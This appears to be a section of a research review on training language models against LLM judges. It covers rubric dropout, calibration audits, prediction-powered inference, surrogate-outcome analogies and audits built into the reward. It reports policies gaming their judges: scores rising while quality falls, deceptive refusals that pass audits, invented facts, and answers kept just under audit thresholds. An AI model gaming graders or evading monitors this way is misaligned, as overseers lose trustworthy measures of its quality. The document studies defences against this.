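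### Dropping part of the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time. All answers to the same question are graded on the same criteria in that step, so their scores remain comparable.

Without dropout, training clearly failed for the study's largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference. On hard HealthBench questions, the judge's score climbed to 72%, while the reference's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On a set of research questions, the reference's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

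With half the criteria dropped, the reference's average score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on the medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on the research questions. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the research score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.5% and 31.2% on the medical questions. Dropout is therefore more useful to developers who can't get regular reference scores, because those who can could get most of the benefit by stopping training near the peak.

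Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a clear layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time ($0.5^3$). Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it further improved the reference's scores in both subjects and at every policy size. On medical questions, an alternative that gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed averaged 27.0%, worse than ordinary training.

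Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. If the full rubric never penalises false claims, no random part of it will either, so there is no reason to expect dropout to prevent the failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found under the strong judge.

### Forecasting the human-rated gain

It would be better to know before training how much people will benefit from a higher score. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a way to estimate this from a few hundred items that have a judge's score and at least two human ratings each. They imagine optimisation as gradually giving more weight to high-scoring items. The strength of the optimisation, $d$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For small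 $d$, the gain in average human rating is approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the judge's score and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. $A$ depends on how well the score goes with human ratings overall. $B$ is a correction for how ratings behave as the weight moves towards high scores, and it is negative when the gain starts to level off.

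Suppose the score and the rating have a correlation of 0.5, and we measure ratings in standard deviations. Then $A$ is 0.71, and at $d = 0.10$ the first term predicts a gain of 0.22. If $B$ is −0.5, the forecast falls to 0.17, so two judges with the same correlation can produce different gains. Gao and colleagues had found that a curve of this shape, with a negative second term, fit their gold model's score when they kept the best of several answers.

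The forecasts worked well on existing texts. On a set of machine-written summaries, the average human-rated gain at $d = 0.10$ was 0.215 points, and the forecast missed by 0.017 on average. A forecast using $A$ alone missed by 0.031. The researchers checked the forecasts against human ratings of items they had not used to make them, which is better evidence than another model's score. But they only reweighted existing texts, so no policy could produce a new kind of answer.

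The range is also very narrow. For scores without ties, simply writing two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one gives

$$d = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.19,$$

which is nearly twice the limit of 0.10 up to which Choi and colleagues mainly checked the method. Of 2,101 combinations of data and selection strength that they examined, only four fell within the limit.

One experiment used real training, on a small policy that learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A second reward model, not used in the training, stood in for people. The policy achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance. The method's forecast was barely informative, with an average error of 0.017 compared with 0.021 for a forecast of no gain. The method can help a developer decide whether gentle selection by a judge is worthwhile, but it offers no assurance about hundreds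 of steps of reinforcement learning.

### When the reference judge becomes a target

Developers can use a stronger reference judge to find mistakes that only the weak judge makes, and to see when further training has stopped improving the answers by the reference judge's standard. Using a stronger model as the training judge also limits the damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating that GPT-5.4 gave without the rubric fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 points after training with the weak one. In the science runs, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points. But a rising reference score cannot show that people would prefer the new answers, and it becomes weaker evidence once the developer has used it to make decisions.

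Choosing a checkpoint is the most common such decision. Suppose a developer saves 47 equally good checkpoints, and the reference judge scores each with an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will on average appear 2.2 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real exaggeration is usually smaller, and grading the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the part that comes from chance. If the reference judge consistently overrates something, such as a confident tone, the developer will tend to select the checkpoint with the most of it, and new questions will not correct that error.

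Raychev and colleagues' follow-up test shows how much an apparent advantage can shrink under another judge. They took the checkpoints that their reference scored highest from two pairs of runs, and had a different Qwen3 model compare the stories on 80 prompts. In the reference's ratings, the policies trained by judges that answered directly led by 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60 of 80 comparisons. Under the new judge they won 42, which is consistent with no advantage (95% confidence interval for the win rate 42% to 63%). The new judge followed different instructions and may have been the one that was wrong, so the test doesn't settle which policies wrote better stories. But few readers would want 94% of stories to begin with the same line, as they did at the best-scoring checkpoint of one of the favoured runs.

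The same selection happens less obviously when a developer uses the reference to compare learning rates, rubrics or training judges, and keeps whichever the reference scores highest. Each choice has a much weaker effect than training directly against the reference, but the effects add up over many runs. Retraining the small judge on the cases where it disagreed with the reference goes further, because the next policy will learn indirectly from the reference's scores, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

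As a precaution, the developer can keep a second reference judge, preferably one without the rubric, out of all these decisions and use it only on the final policy. If the developer trains again because of that judge's score, the judge has become part of the selection too, and the next version will need a different check.

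## Spending human labels on audits

A second reference judge that is not used in any decision can reveal when a policy has only learned to score well with the first one. But the second judge is also a model, so the developer still has to ask physicians whether they approve of the new answers. Suppose the budget covers a few hundred physician ratings per policy, while the judge can score tens of thousands of answers for very little money. Statisticians have several ways to combine the ratings with the scores. These methods differ mainly in whether physicians rate the old policy's answers, the new policy's, or both.

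### Forecasting from several early measures

The cheapest arrangement uses ratings of old answers only. Economists do something similar when they evaluate programmes whose benefits take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast of the late outcome. Let $S$ be the list of early measures, $X$ what researchers know about a person beforehand, and $Y$ the late outcome. The *surrogate index* is

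$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x].$$

Researchers estimate the surrogate index from people whose late outcomes they already know. They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. If the index is linear, with weight $\gamma_k$ on measure $k$, and the treatment changes that measure by $\alpha_k$, the forecast is $\sum_k \gamma_k \alpha_k$. Persson and colleagues' calibration function is a surrogate index with a single early measure.

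Athey and colleagues tried the index on GAIN, a Californian job programme from the 1980s. Evaluators had randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside to the programme or to a control group, and over nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the nine-year results and forecast them from the early data. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how early employment relates to later employment.

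| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Forecast of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the forecast was very good, and much better than assuming that the early effect would last. With one quarter, it was badly wrong, although its standard error was only 0.3 points. The method assumes surrogacy and comparability, and Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. They could tell that six quarters were enough only because they also had the nine-year results.

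Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Clicks on adverts may predict purchases well as long as the adverts are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without raising purchases. Adding the time people spend on the website helps to distinguish clickbait from informative adverts. A developer could likewise combine the judge's score with the answer's length and the number of claims that a database search fails to confirm. A second judge's score would add less if both judges make the same mistakes.

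### Correcting the judge's average

A developer who can get ratings of the *new* policy's answers needs neither assumption. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, in which a small labelled sample measures the error in a large set of machine predictions. For an average, let $\tilde s_i$ be the judge's score for each of $N$ unlabelled answers. For another $n$ answers, physicians have supplied ratings $s_j$ and the judge has supplied scores $\tilde s_j$. The corrected average is

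$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. Physicians read another 400 and accept 66%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 400. The judge's pass rate on those 400 is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 13 = 65%. This estimate is unbiased however lenient the judge is, as long as the 400 answers are a random sample of the new policy's answers.

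The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde s)}{n}.$$

Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how closely the judge follows physicians from answer to answer, and a poor judge can make it larger than the variance of the physicians' ratings alone. If ratings and scores vary equally, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the judge:

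$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \lambda \tilde s_j).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, each physician's rating is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and ratings. A correlation of 0.5 makes 400 ratings as informative as 533. A correlation of 0.9 makes them as informative as about 2,100.

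### Why a judge saves little on the best models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this formula when both scores and ratings are pass/fail. They also show that if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades answers correctly, the squared correlation $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores.

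A judge can save fewer human labels as the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in Schultzberg's example passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. When 65% of the policy's answers are good, $\rho^2$ is 0.69 and each human label is worth 3.2 labels used without the judge. When 95% are good, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.28 and each label is worth only 1.4. The judge then agrees with people on 90% of answers, a smaller share than the policy gets right, and most of the answers it fails are good.

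High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any human labels. If 95% of answers are good and a judge passes a random 95% without reading them, it agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and has no bias on average. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the truth, so it saves no labels.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that pass/fail judging cut the number of human labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested are now old, but the proof applies to any model as long as grading is about as hard as answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could cut the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A rubric written by physicians may make grading much easier than answering, so a judge is more likely to save many labels on a small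 medical policy than on a frontier model answering questions the judge would also get wrong.

### Calibrating once and auditing each policy

Landesberg and Narayan try to get more from the labels by reusing what they learn from one policy on the next. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Every policy answers the same prompts, and the judge scores all the answers.
2. The expensive grader labels a random sample of the current policy's answers. A calibration function $f$, which converts judge scores into expected labels, is fitted to this sample so that a higher score never predicts a lower label. A variant also uses the answer's length, because judges often favour long answers.
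3. The developer applies $f$ to each policy's scores and averages the results.
4. For each new policy, the expensive grader labels a small random sample of answers. The developer tests whether the *mean residual*, the average of $Y - f(S, X)$, is zero.

The fourth step, the *transport audit*, uses the mean residual, which is the policy's true average minus its calibrated average. A residual of −0.10 means that the calibrated scores are 0.10 too high on average. The developer keeps using $f$ if the policy passes, and otherwise either refits $f$ with labels from that policy or stops making claims about the policy's absolute quality. Passing requires less than the Prentice criterion does, because only the average has to be right.

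The benchmark compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The policies were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a new prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. With labels for about 250 answers, 5% of those used in calibration, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

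That was the best setting. Across all sample sizes and labelling rates, the average was 94%, compared with 91% for raw judge scores. The ranking was also fairly easy, because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy.

Calibration helped much more with the size of the scores. The 95% confidence intervals around raw judge averages never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because more prompts only narrowed them around the wrong number. Treating $f$ as exact also gave intervals that were too narrow. Landesberg and Narayan fixed this by adding a correction like the prediction-powered one and refitting $f$ on many resampled datasets. About 95% of the intervals then contained the true value.

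Three of the four new policies passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge greatly overrated it. Reading a few of its answers would also have revealed this. A more realistic test used programming problems, with software tests as the outcome. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the mean residual was −0.065, a bias that would be much harder to spot by reading.

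In the main benchmark, though, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, so passing the audit is evidence only about the link between two models. The policy that learned to write deceptive refusals could pass such an audit, because its reference judge rated those refusals highly. If physicians supply the labels, the same procedure tests the link to the final outcome, but 250 labels would take about 42 hours of a physician's time, whereas GPT-5's cost 55 cents.

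Reusing $f$ can also make a better new policy look worse than it is if the labels came from a weak old policy, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan set the share of positive labels to 30% in the calibration sample and left it at about 51% in the test data. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low. An older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, stayed accurate, but when the two samples matched, its intervals were about nine times as wide as the calibrated estimate's. The audit can reveal this downward bias as well as leniency.

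### How many answers to label

An audit should be large enough to detect the smallest shift that would change the decision. Let $\delta$ be that shift and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the residuals. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of $\delta$, the developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

labels. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $(2.8 \times 5)^2 = 196$. At ten minutes per answer, one physician would need about 33 hours. The calculation treats $f$ as exact, so a calibration function fitted to few labels calls for a larger audit.

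Landesberg and Narayan recommend roughly 50 to 200 labels per policy. With the same $\sigma$, 50 labels would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.10 or more. Detecting a shift of 0.02, which might be the whole improvement from a training run, would take 1,225 labels. Testing several policies also requires more labels for each, because every test adds another chance of a false alarm. Four audits with a combined false-alarm rate of 5% need about 280 labels each to detect a shift of 0.05.

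As with the Prentice criterion, a pass means little without its confidence interval. If 196 labels give a mean residual of −0.02, the 95% interval runs from −0.055 to 0.015. The policy passes, but the judge may still be overrating it by 0.05.

### Rare failures behind a good average

The judge can make serious mistakes even when the mean residual is zero. Suppose 1% of the new policy's answers give dangerous advice, and the calibrated judge scores them 0.9 while physicians score them 0. These answers lower the mean residual by only 0.009, and detecting a shift that small would take about 6,000 labels. If the judge also underrates the other 99% of answers by about 0.009, the mean residual is zero, and the average won't reveal a problem however many answers physicians label.

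Physicians can still recognise a dangerous answer, so the audit form should ask about danger separately from the overall rating. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 196 will contain about two on average, but has a 14% chance of containing none. If physicians find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence would take about 3,000 random answers with no dangerous ones among them.

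Sampling more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm makes better use of the budget. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers concern emergencies. Physicians could rate half of those and 1% of the rest, which makes 198 ratings. A purely random sample of that size would include about four emergencies instead of 100. To keep the overall average unbiased, the developer divides each residual by the probability $e_i$ that physicians would rate that answer:

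$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(S_i, X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} \frac{Y_i - f(S_i, X_i)}{e_i}.$$

Emergency answers then get a weight of 2 and ordinary ones a weight of 100. The overall average becomes less precise, because only 98 ratings represent the ordinary answers. That loss of precision is reasonable for a policy whose worst mistakes happen in emergencies.

Landesberg and Narayan also suggest testing the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. This can reveal a judge that overrates its highest-scoring answers and underrates the rest. But with 196 labels, each tenth has only about 20, which can detect only shifts of roughly 0.16 or more. The developer may do better to choose one or two groups in advance and label more answers in each.

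### When the scores start making decisions

All of these checks describe the judge at one moment. Users' questions change, new policies behave differently, and the judge's provider may update the model. Having people label twenty random answers a week would give the developer 196 new labels about every ten weeks, enough to repeat the audit.

Tracking effects on users is harder, because once the developer relies on the judge, it stops collecting the data that would show whether the judge still works. In Schultzberg's customer support example, the company now runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, so it never learns how the changes it ships without a test affect users. If large gains in the score stop producing more resolved problems, the company's A/B tests may not show it.

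More data from the tested changes would not help. Schultzberg proves that for any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0 to 100%, some relationship between scores and outcomes fits the tested changes equally well. The company therefore needs outcomes from changes it would otherwise have shipped without a test, and Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction of them to an A/B test. The choice has to be random because engineers would probably pick the changes they had doubts about. Auditing some of the discarded changes as well would show whether the judge is rejecting good changes.

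These audits are informative but accumulate slowly. In the example, shipped changes should improve real resolutions by 0.38 percentage points on average. Under the same statistical model, about eight audits give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that average to zero. But only 14% of changes ship under the rule, so a company that audits a fifth of those will have to develop nearly 300 changes before it has eight audits. Detecting a fall by half would take four times as many audits. A company that develops 50 changes a year should probably audit every change it ships on the judge's score, at least at first, so using the judge will save it fewer A/B tests than the rule implies.

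### What accelerated approval requires afterwards

The FDA accepts a similar risk when it grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. If the company doesn't confirm the benefit in a further trial, the agency can withdraw the approval for that use, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. The FDA withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer on these grounds three years after granting it.

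In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, based on a small trial in which the drug slightly raised levels of dystrophin, a muscle protein. Both an advisory committee and the agency's own scientific staff had recommended against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the Federation of American Scientists wrote about them, no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit. A developer makes the same mistake by shipping models from a second and third training run based on a judge's score before anyone has checked how the first one affected users.

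The Federation also points out that a company has little incentive to run a study that might show its surrogate doesn't work. The team that built a judge is in the same position, so someone else should choose the audit sample and report the result.

Payers can also add pressure. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and clinical outcomes in the main trials. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, responded by covering this class of drugs only for patients in approved studies. A developer could similarly limit a provisional release to users whose outcomes it is measuring.

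US rules now try to prevent long delays in confirmatory trials. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and the agency's 2026 draft guidance on myeloma says the trial usually should be. An AI developer can do the equivalent by starting the audit before release, while a comparison group still exists and before anyone has a successful launch to defend.

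### Audits during training

Audits can also be built into the reward, so that the policy has less to gain from misleading the judge. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how often to audit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small policy, against a reward model that could not verify facts. Without audits, the trained policy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% of test questions, up from 83% before training.

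In the audited runs, each answer had a probability $p$ of a check by a more accurate "gold" grader. Let $z_p$ be the ordinary reward, $z_g$ the gold grader's score on the same scale, and $\tau$ a tolerance for small disagreements. An unaudited answer received $z_p$, and an audited one received

$$z_g - F \max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau),$$

where $F$ sets the size of the fine for an answer that the reward model had overrated. The researchers kept $pF$ at 1, so rare audits came with heavy fines and frequent audits with light ones. Because the gold scores were now part of the training target, two separate judge models compared the final answers with those from before training:

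| Audits | Fine $F$ | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% of answers | 20 | about 70.8% |
| Random, 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted, 8.2% of answers | 20 | 73.1% |

Across the three random schemes, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the rate from there added less than a point. Wang and colleagues think that rare audits do poorly in part because a few very large fines dominate the training updates. Auditing 5% of answers without fines gave a win rate of 68.0%, so the fines seem to matter as well as the better scores.

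The targeted scheme audited answers that the main reward model scored much higher than a second one did. It had the highest win rate, but it also used more audits than the 5% scheme, and the gain per audit was about the same. The number of audits was harder to control, because the two models' scores differed more as training went on, and the share of answers audited rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%. The policy could also learn to keep answers just below the threshold for an audit, which random audits don't have. There was a slight excess of answers there, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

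Physicians could not have done these audits, because each run produced 307,200 answers. At ten minutes per answer, auditing 20% of them would take one physician about five years, and auditing 2% would take six months. The gold grader was the average of two reward models, and the win rates also came from models, so the experiment supports frequent, mild checks by a better model but doesn't show that people would prefer the results. A developer with a few hundred physician ratings would get little from spreading them across training. The ratings are more useful for auditing the finished policy, but they are a fair test of it only if none of them were used in the reward.
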